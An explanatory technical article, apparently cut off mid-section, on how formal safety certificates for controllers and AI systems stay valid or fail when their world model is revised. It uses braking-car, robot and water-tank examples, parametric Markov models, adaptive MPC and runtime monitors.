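# Keeping safety certificates valid when a world model is revised by new data

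## What a safety certificate claims and how a model revision can break it

A safety certificate is a checkable proof that an AI system or automatic controller behaves acceptably in a mathematical model of its surroundings, or a proven bound on the probability that it does. Engineers already produce such proofs for some trains, robots and aircraft systems, and some AI researchers want them for far more capable systems. Each proof is about the model, which can change because brakes wear, new measurements come in, an engineer finds a mistake in an equation, or the system keeps learning after its release. Whoever runs the system must then work out whether a proof about the old model is still relevant to what the system is doing.

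### World model, specification and verifier

This section takes its terms from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that builds safety guarantees from three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the world model covers the vehicle's parts, other road users and the weather, and the specification is a ranked set of driving rules.

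Formally, a policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns probabilities for the next action. A world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because a modeller may know what a pedestrian could do next but not how likely each option is. The verifier then has to check every distribution in the set. The specification φ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability of an hour without a collision. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted region.

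A certificate then has the form "policy π satisfies φ in every model in the set M". M is the *certified range*, the set of world models that the proof covers. A careful certificate also states whether one model in M applies throughout or different models may apply at different times. A proof that allows switching also covers the case where the model stays fixed, but the reverse does not hold in general.

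Machine-learning researchers often use "world model" more narrowly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions. Such a model does not by itself supply a set M, so anyone who wants a certificate has to construct M around the model's predictions.

### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with 45 m of clear road ahead, and reaction time is zero. The policy is to brake fully, and the specification is that the car stops before the clear road ends. The certificate assumes that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s². A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. With the weakest braking the certificate allows, that is 400/10 = 40 m, which leaves 5 m to spare. The certified range is every model with b ≥ 5 m/s².

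Published proofs use the same formula. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a train that must halt before a set point, and *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) applies it to a car approaching an obstacle. For the car above, the proof can track h = d − v²/10, where d is the clear road remaining. This is a *barrier function*, a function of the state whose sign separates safe from unsafe states and which the dynamics cannot push across zero. While the car brakes at its actual rate b, d falls at rate v and v²/10 falls at rate vb/5, so h changes at rate v(b/5 − 1). That rate is never negative as long as b ≥ 5, and this is the only step where the proof uses the assumption about the brakes.

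### A true theorem about the wrong world

If the brakes turn out to be weaker than 5 m/s², the theorem "if b ≥ 5, the car stops within 40 m" is still true, but the car does not meet its condition.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives an example of a valid proof that doesn't make a real system safer. The theorem prover KeYmaera X, which has helped engineers verify ground robots, railway systems and the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X, can also prove a textbook result about a bouncing ball. If the file is renamed from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx, the proof still succeeds, but it doesn't make any car safer. The model is inaccurate even for balls, because it assumes that they lose no speed at each bounce, and a real ball violates the runtime checks derived from the proof.

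Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model's assumptions "may hold only part of the time", and they give a rule for how much this weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a specification proved over n steps will hold. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that is about 37%. A small chance of error per step can therefore remove most of a guarantee over a long horizon, and a revision is often a sign that ε was set too low.

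### The inclusion rule

Let M′ be the set of models that the revised evidence leaves open. If M′ lies inside M, the certificate carries over with no new proof, because π satisfies φ in every model in M. For example, if new tests put the braking at 6 to 7 m/s², the car stops in 29 to 33 m, and the proof that assumed 5 m/s² still holds.

Formal-methods researchers call this rule refinement. Program A refines program B if B can do everything A can do, so any safety property of B also holds for A. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal case study of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model for self-driving cars, uses refinement to transfer proofs between programs.

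If M′ includes models outside M, the proof does not cover them, and the car may be safe or unsafe under them. Suppose the new tests support a lower bound on braking of only 4 m/s², so the car may need 50 m to stop. At that rate, the barrier function h drops by 0.2 m for every metre travelled and reaches zero after 25 m, and the car is still moving at 6.3 m/s when it reaches the end of the clear road. A lower bound of 4.5 m/s² also breaks the proof, because h still falls, but the car needs only 44.4 m and stops about half a metre before the end of the clear road. The car needs a braking rate of at least 400/90, or roughly 4.44 m/s², to stop in time, so if the lower bound is between 4.44 and the certificate's 5 m/s², the car is safe but the certificate does not prove it.

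If the data rule out every model in M, they no longer support the guarantee, but this is not evidence of danger. For example, tests that place the braking deceleration between 4.5 and 4.9 m/s² rule out every model in the certified range, yet the car still stops in time.

| Revised braking estimate (m/s²) | Relation to certified range (5 or more) | Longest stopping distance | Does the old proof apply? | Does the car stop within 45 m? |
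|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | inside | 33.3 m | yes | yes |
| 4.5 to 6 | partly outside | 44.4 m | no | yes |
| 4 to 6 | partly outside | 50 m | no | not at the low end |
| 4.5 to 4.9 | no overlap | 44.4 m | no | yes |

Partial overlap still gives a probabilistic guarantee when the revised model assigns probabilities to its members. If the evidence gives a 95% chance that b ≥ 5, the car stops in time with a probability of at least 95%. The rule also assumes that M′ contains the real car. A statistical interval does so only at its stated confidence, so a 99% interval supports the conclusion with only 99% confidence.

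### More data need not shrink the set

In some systems, learning only ever narrows M′, so a certificate that covered the first model covers all later ones. Fulton and Platzer start with a finite collection of candidate models, permit only actions that are safe under all of them, and discard each model that observations contradict. Their safety theorem requires the accurate model to be in the collection from the start. Feng and colleagues update a global bound on an unknown quantity only when the new value is tighter, and they require proofs in which a tighter bound can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Both designs suit facts that do not change over time.

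A car's brakes can weaken after they are tested. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Zhang et al., 2019) treats a linear system with an unknown offset that drifts by a bounded amount per step. Each measurement confines the offset to a region, and the method loosens that constraint by the maximum drift at every later step, so the set of possible offsets can grow as well as shrink. Suppose the car's brakes can lose up to 0.1 m/s² a week. A test that shows at least 5.5 m/s² today then supports only 4.5 m/s² ten weeks from now. Without a fresh test, the certificate loses its support after week five, when the lower bound drops below 5.0 m/s², even though nobody has observed anything wrong.

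New data can also contradict old data. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) presents a method that learns an interval for each transition probability in a model. The interval normally narrows as observations come in, but it widens again when they suggest that the true probability lies outside it, so a new interval may not lie inside the previous one.

A stranger effect is *dilation*, which *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines as an interval of probabilities that gets wider whatever one observes. For example, someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose chance of heads is completely unknown. The chance that the fair coin shows heads is exactly one half. If they then learn that the two coins match, the chance that the fair coin shows heads becomes the second coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The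 range is just as wide if they learn that the coins differ. Since Dalrymple and colleagues allow world models that return sets of probabilities, a certificate that follows their definition could have this problem. It is unclear how often this would matter in practice.

### Parameters, bounds and structure

M′ is easiest to compare with M when the revision only changes a parameter. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) gives the braking distance as mv²/2F, where m is the mass and F is the maximum braking force. If the car is loaded to 1.2 times its mass and keeps the same brakes, the guaranteed deceleration drops from 5 to about 4.17 m/s² and the stopping distance becomes 48 m. Comparing two numbers is enough to show that the certificate fails.

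A model revision can change the uncertainty bounds without changing the best estimate. If tests still give a best estimate of 5.5 m/s² but the margin of error grows from 0.3 to 0.8, the lower bound falls from 5.2 to 4.7, which is outside the certified range. Because the proof depends on the bounds, a new model can make better predictions on average and still break a certificate that the old model supported.

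Structural revisions change the model's equations. Fulton and Platzer provide a small library of updates that rewrite a model and its proof together, covering all of these types of revision. One update fills in a measured value for a parameter, another replaces a worst-case bound with a closer approximation, another adds a disturbance term, and another makes a stationary obstacle move. Some structural changes can be expressed in the old model's terms. For example, a 5% downhill slope reduces braking by about 0.5 m/s², so an engineer can treat it as weaker brakes.

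Other revisions are harder to translate. Suppose the obstacle at the end of the clear road moves towards the car at 2 m/s. The brakes still deliver 5 m/s², which is within the certified range, but the car hits the obstacle after 3.2 seconds. A check that compared only the braking figures would have passed this revision, so inclusion has to hold between whole models. If a revision replaces the variables themselves, someone must first build a translation between the old description and the new one.

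### Changing the policy is a separate matter

A certificate applies to a specific policy over a range of models, so the inclusion rule holds only for that policy. Engineers who revise a model often retrain the policy on it, which produces a new policy π′. A proof about π does not extend to π′, even when M′ lies well inside M.

Whether revising the model immediately changes the system's behaviour depends on how the system uses the model. Wang and colleagues distinguish planning with a model from learning in imagination. A planner uses the model before each action, so a revision changes its behaviour immediately. A policy trained on imagined experience may never use the model after deployment. In that case, its behaviour, including any biases it learned from the old model, stays the same until someone retrains it.

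One way to avoid this problem is to certify a whole class of policies. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove a risk bound for every controller that respects a given filter, so an operator can swap one language model for another without recomputing anything. There are also hazards besides retraining. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), adaptation can miscalibrate monitors, the runtime checks that compare observations with a certificate's assumptions, and make a safety filter incompatible with the system it guards.

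Stolz and colleagues tested the two kinds of change separately. They simulated a vehicle that steers among ten round obstacles under a neural-network policy. A safety shield uses the braking-distance formula to identify unsafe actions and replaces each with the nearest safe one. They trained the policy at one mass and one braking force, then varied both. When the shield kept the original values, collisions occurred mainly at low braking force and high mass, as the car example would predict. Updating the shield without changing the policy eliminated collisions across all the values tested. Fine-tuning or retraining the policy afterwards improved performance when the vehicle could accelerate harder, but made little difference otherwise.

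The simulation was a favorable test for the method because it had no noise and the shield received the exact new parameters, so nobody had to estimate M′ from data. The repair was also easy because everything relevant to safety was in one formula with known inputs. A learned policy without a shield has no such formula to update with a new braking force.

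## Choosing in advance which model revisions the certificate covers

An engineer who expects the model to change can prove safety for a larger range of models than current evidence requires. Later revisions within that range need no new proof, by the inclusion rule. However, the policy performs worse because it has to be safe even under models that never turn out to be true.

### Bounds on parameters and disturbances

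For the braking car, the engineer can assume weaker brakes. A car with d metres of clear road and braking of at least b can stop in time from any speed up to √(2bd). With 45 m of road, a certificate for b ≥ 5 m/s² allows 21.2 m/s, while one for b ≥ 4 m/s² allows only 19.0 m/s. The wider certificate stays valid if a test lowers the bound to 4 m/s². But it limits the car to about 19 m/s with 45 m of clear road, even while the brakes deliver 6 m/s² and the car could stop from 23 m/s.

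The benefit of this depends on how fast the brakes wear. In the earlier example, where a test showed at least 5.5 m/s² and the brakes could lose 0.1 m/s² a week, the certificate for 4 m/s² would stay supported for fifteen weeks instead of five. Reducing the speed by about 10% therefore adds ten weeks.

An engineer can also put the allowance into a disturbance term, which is useful when it is hard to predict which parameter will be wrong. Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Adaptive Tube MPC*, do this for systems of the form x′ = Ax + Bu + d, where x is the state, u the control input, d an outside disturbance and x′ the next state. They write the model with the current estimates Â and B̂ and collect everything else in one term, w = (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u + d. A proof that holds for every w in a set W covers all values of A and B for which w stays in W.

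Covering model error with a single disturbance bound can be too conservative. If a state variable x never exceeds 20 in magnitude and its coefficient is wrong by at most 0.1, the error can add as much as 2 to the disturbance bound. Near x = 0 the real error is almost zero, but a single bound allows for an error of 2 everywhere. Dey and Bhasin reduce this conservatism by working out which states the system can reach in each of the next few steps and computing a separate disturbance set for each step.

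### Plans that survive each narrowing of the range

With a fixed range, the car must still allow for weak brakes even after tests have shown that its brakes are strong. Adaptive model predictive control starts with a wide range and lets the controller stop allowing for values that the data rule out. A model predictive controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again. The adaptive version also updates its model between plans.

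In *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2019) study linear systems with an unknown but constant parameter θ and disturbances within a known bound. The engineer supplies an initial set Θ₀ that contains θ. After each step, the controller discards the values of θ that could not have produced the observed state under any disturbance within the bound. To keep the computation manageable, it stores the remaining set as a shape with a fixed number of flat sides, which may be slightly larger than the exact set. Each new set still lies inside the previous one and contains the true θ.

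For the car, Θ₀ might be braking between 4 and 8 m/s², with tests that measure braking to within 0.5 m/s². A reading of 6.0 narrows the range to 5.5–6.5, and a further reading of 5.9 narrows it to 5.5–6.4. The speed limit for 45 m of road then rises from 19.0 to 22.2 m/s.

The controller needs a guarantee that it will still have a safe plan after each update. Each plan comes with a "tube", a sequence of regions, one for each future step, that contain the state for every θ in the current set and every permitted disturbance. All the regions satisfy the system's limits, and the last one is a *safe set*, a set of states in which a given controller can keep the system as long as the model's assumptions hold. Here that controller is a feedback rule that multiplies the state by a constant matrix K.

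Lu and colleagues prove that if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later time step. At each time step, they build a new plan from the previous one by dropping the step the system has already taken and adding one step of the fixed feedback rule at the end. The previous plan met its constraints for every θ in the old set. The new set lies inside the old one, so by the inclusion rule the new plan meets them too.

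The controller can choose among safe plans using a single best estimate of θ, while the constraints hold for every θ in the set. Revising the best estimate can therefore change what the system does without violating the constraints. This suits a learning system, because best estimates change much more than well-chosen bounds do.

The proof assumes that θ stays constant, that Θ₀ contains it, that the disturbance bound is correct and that one feedback rule works for every value in Θ₀. Brake wear violates the first condition. If the set of possible θ values has to grow again, the shifted plan may fail for values that were added back. The set also shrinks only if the data are informative, and driving without hard braking provides little information about the brakes. Lu and colleagues therefore let the engineer add a reward for plans that reveal more about θ.

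Similar results exist for nonlinear systems. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019) proves that the controller keeps a feasible plan while both the best estimate and the uncertainty set change. A new estimate shifts the predicted path, so the proof includes an allowance for the size of the update. *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022) reports that most nonlinear schemes need the parameter set to have a simple shape, such as a ball or a hypercube, and presents a method that does not. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) restricts the estimator instead, letting it move only to values for which the controller still has a feasible plan.

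### Formulas computed before deployment

When a specification limits the probability of a bad outcome, the engineer can sometimes leave the model's probabilities as symbols and derive a formula for that outcome's probability. After a revision, the system puts the new numbers into the formula.

Suppose a robot attempts a task. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and causes a fault with probability q, and otherwise the robot tries again. Let F be the probability that the process ends in a fault. Either the fault happens on the first attempt, or the robot repeats and faces the same probability F again, so F = q + (1 − p − q)F. Solving for F gives

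P(fault) = q/(p + q).

If the specification allows at most 0.01, the robot is within the limit exactly when 100q ≤ p + q, or equivalently p ≥ 99q.

| p | q | 99q | P(fault) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.52% | yes |
| 0.94 | 0.012 | 1.188 | 1.26% | no |
| 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.50% | yes |

The robot in the last row needs about five attempts on average, but it is slightly safer than the robot in the top row. A certificate with separate bounds, such as p ≥ 0.9 and q ≤ 0.009, would also be valid, but it would exclude this robot, whereas the formula gives the whole certified range. If the data give intervals for p and q, it is enough to test the lowest p with the highest q, because the fault probability decreases as p increases and increases with q.

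Computer scientists call such models *parametric Markov models*. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and the parametric version replaces some of these probabilities with symbols. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) surveys the software, which includes PARAM, the first such tool, and the model checkers PRISM, Storm and EPMC. These tools can derive formulas, search for parameter values that meet a requirement, or prove that no values in a region violate it. Such a proof is a certificate whose certified range is that region. According to the survey, a proof for a whole region is harder to obtain than one good set of values, and the algorithms scale poorly.

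The formula stays a ratio of polynomials only while the same transitions remain possible. If both p and q fall to zero, the robot above repeats the attempt forever and the formula becomes 0/0. If engineers discover that an attempt can also leave the robot stuck, they have to derive a new formula.

Markov decision processes, where a policy chooses among actions, are harder to handle because the best action can change with the parameters. Andriushchenko and colleagues call the resulting formulas "typically prohibitive". Fixing a memoryless policy first avoids this problem because it reduces the decision process to a Markov chain. The survey lists finding one policy that works for all parameter values as an open challenge.

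### A robot that helps people get dressed

*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses such formulas while it runs. The robot helps a person put on a garment, which may snag. The model has ten states, including normal dressing, a possible snag, a snag that gets worse unnoticed, a request for human help, an attempt by the robot to free the garment, and giving up. The specification comes from a hazard analysis and includes limits such as keeping the probability of giving up below 10%.

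PRISM and PARAM derive the formulas before deployment. The formula for the probability of successfully dealing with a snag is a ratio of two long polynomials in five probabilities. During dressing, the robot updates these five probabilities from its sensors and from what the person tells it. Each estimate mixes a prior value with an average of the observations, which count for more as they accumulate. For instance, if a prior of 0.9 counts as ten observations and six of the next ten attempts succeed, the estimate becomes 0.75. Recent observations can count for more than old ones, so that the estimate follows changes in the person's behaviour. The robot then puts the estimates into the formulas and becomes more cautious or stops if a result crosses its limit.

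The robot uses point estimates, so the result is exact only if the estimates are exact. In the simpler example above, five faults in a thousand attempts give an estimate of q = 0.005, which passes. But the same data are consistent with a true q above 0.01, which fails even if every other attempt succeeds. Rafiq and colleagues evaluated their formulas over grids of parameter values. Their physical trials covered the lower-level controller that reacts to force and pain, so the trials are not evidence that the whole loop works on a real robot.

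The paper's formula for the probability that a snag gets worse unnoticed also fails for some inputs. The formula is (100p₂p₃ + 98p₂ − 99)/(88p₂ − 100), where p₂ is the chance of detecting a possible snag and p₃ is the chance that the robot keeps monitoring without acting. With p₂ = 0.9, it gives about 9% at p₃ = 0.1 but −3.8 at p₃ = 1, which can't be a probability. The formula holds the probability of another transition out of the same state constant, and the probabilities of all transitions out of that state must add up to 1, so p₃ cannot take every value from 0 to 1. The printed formula also falls as p₃ rises, although the paper describes the risk as rising. A certificate that uses a formula like this should state which inputs it accepts, and the system should check them.

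The alternative is to verify the updated model again during operation, which takes much more computation than evaluating a formula. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) does this for a network of building-security sensors in Leuven. It estimates probabilities from simulated runs because an exhaustive check takes too much computation for a system with limited time and resources.

### Certified regions for a network's own weights

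A neural network can have millions of parameters, or weights, and one training step may change all of them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, certify a region of weights in advance and keep all later training inside it. They call this region a *locally invariant domain*. It is a connected set T that contains the current weights θ, and every θ′ in T satisfies

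E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here x is an input, y is the correct label and φ is a score where lower is better, such as the error rate. The average is over the data for the original task. The guarantee holds for any new training data and any algorithm that proposes the update, because the last step moves the proposed weights to the nearest point of T.

For example, suppose a classifier with weights (3, 1) accepts an input if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. It must keep accepting the input (1, 2), which currently scores 5. If each weight may move by up to 1.5, the allowed weights form a box. The lowest possible score in the box is 5 − 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so every classifier in it accepts the input. Now suppose training on new data gives the weights (1, −2). With those weights, the input would score −3 and be rejected. Moving each weight to the nearest edge of the box gives (1.5, −0.5) and a score of 0.5, so the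 classifier still accepts the input.

Finding the largest region is intractable, so the method considers only simple shapes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention boxes, which give each weight its own interval, and zonotopes, which can also require some weights to change together. Their detailed algorithm and experiments use boxes. The algorithm passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers, which gives a guaranteed bound on the worst output for each example and takes up to four times the computation of an ordinary evaluation. An optimiser alternates between enlarging the box and raising the penalty for breaking the limit δ. The optimiser uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, so a final check certifies the box with the real score.

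The certificate needs a margin because the average score on N test examples may differ from the average over all possible data. For a score between 0 and 1 and a permitted failure probability β, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). With 1,000 examples and β = 0.01, the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires a worst-case error of at most 5.2% on the sample. With 10,000 examples, that limit rises to 8.5%. The same margin covers every set of weights in the box if the calculation uses each example's worst case over the box and the examples were not used to choose the box.

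Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits, which a small network learned two at a time. The method was competitive with standard ways of preventing a network from forgetting earlier tasks, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. An earlier method with guarantees, InterContiNet, often produced intervals so tight that the network could hardly learn. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the results were broadly similar, although in one setting the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy that methods without guarantees achieved in practice.

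They also trained hate-speech and sentiment classifiers on the outputs of commercial language models and then updated them on other datasets or languages. The updated classifiers kept a certified minimum accuracy on the original task, sometimes with a small loss on the new one. In both these and the photograph tests, the updates changed only a classifier on top of a frozen network. The interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper, and in a deep network the certificate may allow almost no change to the early layers.

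The method certifies the task performance of classifiers and language models, not the dynamics of a world model, and I expect it to be hard to transfer for two reasons. A region that keeps a world model's average prediction error low still allows large errors in the few states where a collision is possible. More importantly, moving an update back into the certified region changes a world model's estimate but not the world it describes. If tests show that the brakes deliver 4.2 m/s², raising the estimate to 5 keeps the model inside the certified range but doesn't help the car stop. An engineer can restrict a classifier's weights, because they are part of the system, but not the strength of the brakes. Restricting the best estimate is harmless only if the constraints hold for every value in a separate set that still contains the true one.

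### How to choose the range

A sensible first step is to check how much model change the policy already tolerates. The car at 20 m/s needs only about 4.44 m/s² of braking, so an engineer who redoes the proof with that number covers more models without slowing the car. Below 4.44, each reduction lowers the car's maximum speed. A certificate for 3 m/s² caps the car at 16.4 m/s, and one for 1 m/s² caps it at 9.5 m/s.

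The size of a certified region is a poor measure of its usefulness. In one of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' runs, the region kept growing during the optimisation, but the regions that were best for learning the next task appeared early. Later growth was mostly in weights that hardly mattered. In another test, a network confined to an ordinary certified region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When a small sample of data from that task was used to help shape the region, accuracy rose to 73% on average, with large variation between runs. Someone who can guess which revisions are coming should therefore choose a region that favours those revisions.

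A certificate can also leave out unlikely models. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, argue that covering every parameter value can be too conservative. They sample environments, such as days with different wind for a drone, and train a policy on half of them. They use the other half to bound how often the policy would perform worse than guaranteed in a new environment. For the drone, tests in 300 environments supported a guaranteed success probability of 0.71, with 99% confidence that the policy would fall below that level in at most 2.7% of new environments. Ignoring the five worst test environments can raise the guaranteed success probability, but the 2.7% bound then rises to 5.2%, or to 7.5% if the ten worst are ignored.

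This works well for variation that the engineer has already sampled. It is less suited to model revisions, which often happen because the world no longer resembles the sample. For example, a sample of different winds doesn't account for a drone's propeller wearing down. The guarantee also doesn't identify the bad 2.7%, so the engineer can't use it to check whether a particular revised model is covered.

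The engineer can also make the policy depend on the current bound. If the proof leaves b as a symbol, as in the parametric proofs of Feng and colleagues, the car's speed limit with 45 m of clear road is √(90b). The car may then drive at 22.2 m/s while the lower bound is 5.5 m/s², and has to slow to 19.0 m/s only when the bound falls to 4 m/s². This allows higher speeds than a fixed limit of 19 m/s, but gives less protection against sudden changes. Suppose the bound falls from 5 to 4 m/s² while the car is travelling at 21.2 m/s with 45 m of clear road. The car may now need 56 m to stop, so lowering the speed limit at that point is too late. A car that never exceeded 19 m/s could still stop in time. The wide fixed range is therefore worth the lower speed when the model can get worse faster than the system can return to safety. If changes are slow, as with ordinary brake wear, a limit that changes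 with the bound gives most of the same safety at a higher speed.

### When no useful policy covers the whole range

If the certificate has to cover brakes that may not work at all, the only safe speed is zero. Other systems have no equivalent of standing still. Suppose a system's state is x, its next state is x′ = ax + u, and the feedback rule is u = −kx. This rule brings the state back to zero only if a − k lies between −1 and 1. Suppose also that the engineer knows only that a lies between 0 and 3. Each value of a has a suitable k, but k must be below 1 when a = 0 and above 2 when a = 3, so no single k works for the whole range. If tests narrow the range to between 1.5 and 3, then k = 2.25 works for all of it.

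Dey and Bhasin address this problem for adaptive model predictive control. Most earlier methods, including that of Lu and colleagues, need one feedback rule for the entire initial parameter set. Such a rule may not exist, and if it does, its safe set may be very small or empty. Dey and Bhasin instead choose a rule for the current best estimate and treat the remaining uncertainty as a disturbance. As the data narrow the parameter set, they compute a new rule and a new safe set. Each new rule only has to be compatible with the previous one.

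When an update leaves the controller without a feasible plan, the method goes back to the previous estimate and feedback rule and enlarges the new parameter set just enough to include the old estimate. The true parameters remain in the set, so this avoids the problem with rounding up the brakes. The controller keeps a plan that covers the true parameters and tries to update again after the next observation.

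The method still needs a non-empty safe set at the start, which rules out very wide ranges. In the example with *a* between 0 and 3, the best starting estimate is 1.5, and the error can reach 1.5 times the state. This disturbance could push the state past its limit in a single step, so the controller cannot start. The engineer would have to narrow the range with supervised tests before deployment, or accept a certificate that excludes some of the models.

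## Testing whether new data leave the certified range

A system keeps producing evidence about its model while it operates. Every time the car brakes hard, for example, its speed readings show how well the brakes work. The operator needs a rule for when such evidence should trigger a *recheck*, a test of whether the existing certificate still satisfies its conditions under the revised model. One observation may be enough to contradict a model that specifies exactly what can and can't happen, but if the model gives probabilities, the operator needs many observations and has to accept some risk of a wrong answer.

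### A monitor derived from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a verified model into a runtime test. The test checks whether the model has any run that leads from one measurement of the system to the next.

Their running example is a water tank. A controller sets the net flow f at least once every ε seconds, and the water level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. The tank can lose at most 1 litre per second, and the controller may not add water faster than would fill the tank before its next turn. Let x⁺ and f⁺ be the level and flow at the second measurement, and t⁺ the time since the controller last acted. The monitor requires

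−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

Suppose the tank holds at most 100 litres and contains 95, and the controller acts every 10 seconds. The flow may then be at most 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.4, the tank should contain 99 litres after 10 seconds. A reading of 99.6 fails the monitor, although the tank hasn't overflowed.

A theorem prover derives this formula from the claim that some run of the model leads from the first measurement to the second. The prover can't prove this claim, which is false for many pairs of measurements, but it can simplify it. It replaces the repeated control loop with a single pass, solves the differential equation for the water level, and substitutes the measured flow and duration for the unknown ones. The remaining arithmetic is the monitor. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes the last step as finishing the proof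 at runtime with concrete measurements. The difficult reasoning is done before deployment, so the running system only has to evaluate a short formula.

Monitoring the specification itself detects a problem only once the tank has overflowed. Monitoring the barrier function h is also too slow. For the car with brakes of 4 m/s², h reaches zero only after 25 m. Monitoring the model's assumption detects the weak brakes sooner, by checking that t seconds of full braking reduce the speed by at least 5t m/s. After half a second, a car that started at 20 m/s must have slowed to 17.5 m/s or less. With the weak brakes it is still travelling at 18 m/s, so the check fails after less than 10 m.

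### What a passed check shows

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of measurements passes, the current state is safe. Each pass shows that the model could have made that step. Together the steps form a complete run of the model, and the original proof covers all such runs.

This theorem covers only the run so far. It doesn't show that the model is correct, because other models could explain the same measurements, and it doesn't show that the next step will pass. A long record of passes is evidence for the certified range only if the data could have contradicted it. For example, a car that never brakes fully will pass every check whatever the state of its brakes.

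The monitor also has to allow for measurement error. In the tank example, the measured level must equal x + f⁺t⁺ exactly, and no real sensor is that accurate. Mitsch and Platzer warn that monitors for exact models are likely to switch rather often to a *fallback controller*, a simpler controller with its own safety proof. They solve this by including sensor error, clock drift and disturbances in the model, so that the proof and the monitor both allow for them.

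Suppose each speed reading of the car can be wrong by 0.1 m/s. Two readings can then understate a drop in speed by 0.2 m/s, so the monitor has to accept a measured drop of 2.3 m/s in half a second instead of 2.5. The readings can also overstate the drop by 0.2 m/s, so a car that just passes may have slowed by only 2.1 m/s, a deceleration of 4.2 m/s². The certificate must cover 4.2 m/s² for a pass to imply safety. Measuring over two seconds raises that figure to 4.8 m/s², but by then the car has used about 30 of its 45 metres.

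### Why a failed check doesn't identify the cause

Suppose the monitor's check fails because the car's measured deceleration is 4.4 m/s². The brakes may be worn, the car may be heavily loaded, or the road may be wet or slope downhill. The speed sensor may also be faulty, or the controller may not have applied the brakes fully. The right response depends on the cause. The model should be revised permanently if the brakes are worn, but only temporarily if the road slopes downhill. If the sensor is faulty, revising the brake model would introduce a second error.

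ModelPlex can isolate one of these causes because it also derives a *controller monitor*, which checks each command against the verified control rules before it reaches the actuators. If this check passes but the model monitor fails, the controller gave a permitted command and the problem lies elsewhere. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent model monitor failures as a sign that engineers should revise the model.

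Fulton and Platzer narrow down the cause further by testing each candidate model with its own ModelPlex monitor. One version of their algorithm also prefers actions that will distinguish between the remaining models, such as braking hard for a moment on an empty road. The method can only identify causes that the candidate models represent. If the data eliminate every candidate, the engineer learns that the cause is something else. Since the method discards a model after a single failure, one faulty reading could eliminate the correct model.

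The size of a prediction error is a poor guide to whether the certificate still applies. Suppose the best estimate of the car's braking is 5.5 m/s². A true value of 8 m/s² would make the prediction badly wrong but leave the certificate valid, while a true value of 4.9 m/s² would be closer to the estimate but outside the certified range. A useful test compares the data with the certified range rather than with the best estimate.

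### Estimating a probability

A single observation can't contradict a model that gives an event a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a certificate covers any robot that succeeds at each attempt at a task with a probability of at least 0.85. One failed attempt doesn't show that a robot's probability of success is below 0.85, so the operator has to estimate it from many attempts.

The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the observed success rate. For N independent attempts and a permitted error probability γ, the interval extends in each direction by

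√(ln(2/γ)/(2N)).

With 1,000 attempts and γ = 0.05, the interval extends 0.043 on either side of the observed success rate. If the robot succeeds 900 times, the interval is 0.857 to 0.943, which is inside the certified range. If it succeeds 800 times, the interval is 0.757 to 0.843, which is outside. If it succeeds 880 times, the interval is 0.837 to 0.923, which is only partly inside the range, so the data neither support nor contradict the certificate. The inclusion rule gives no guarantee in this case, so a cautious operator rechecks the certificate.

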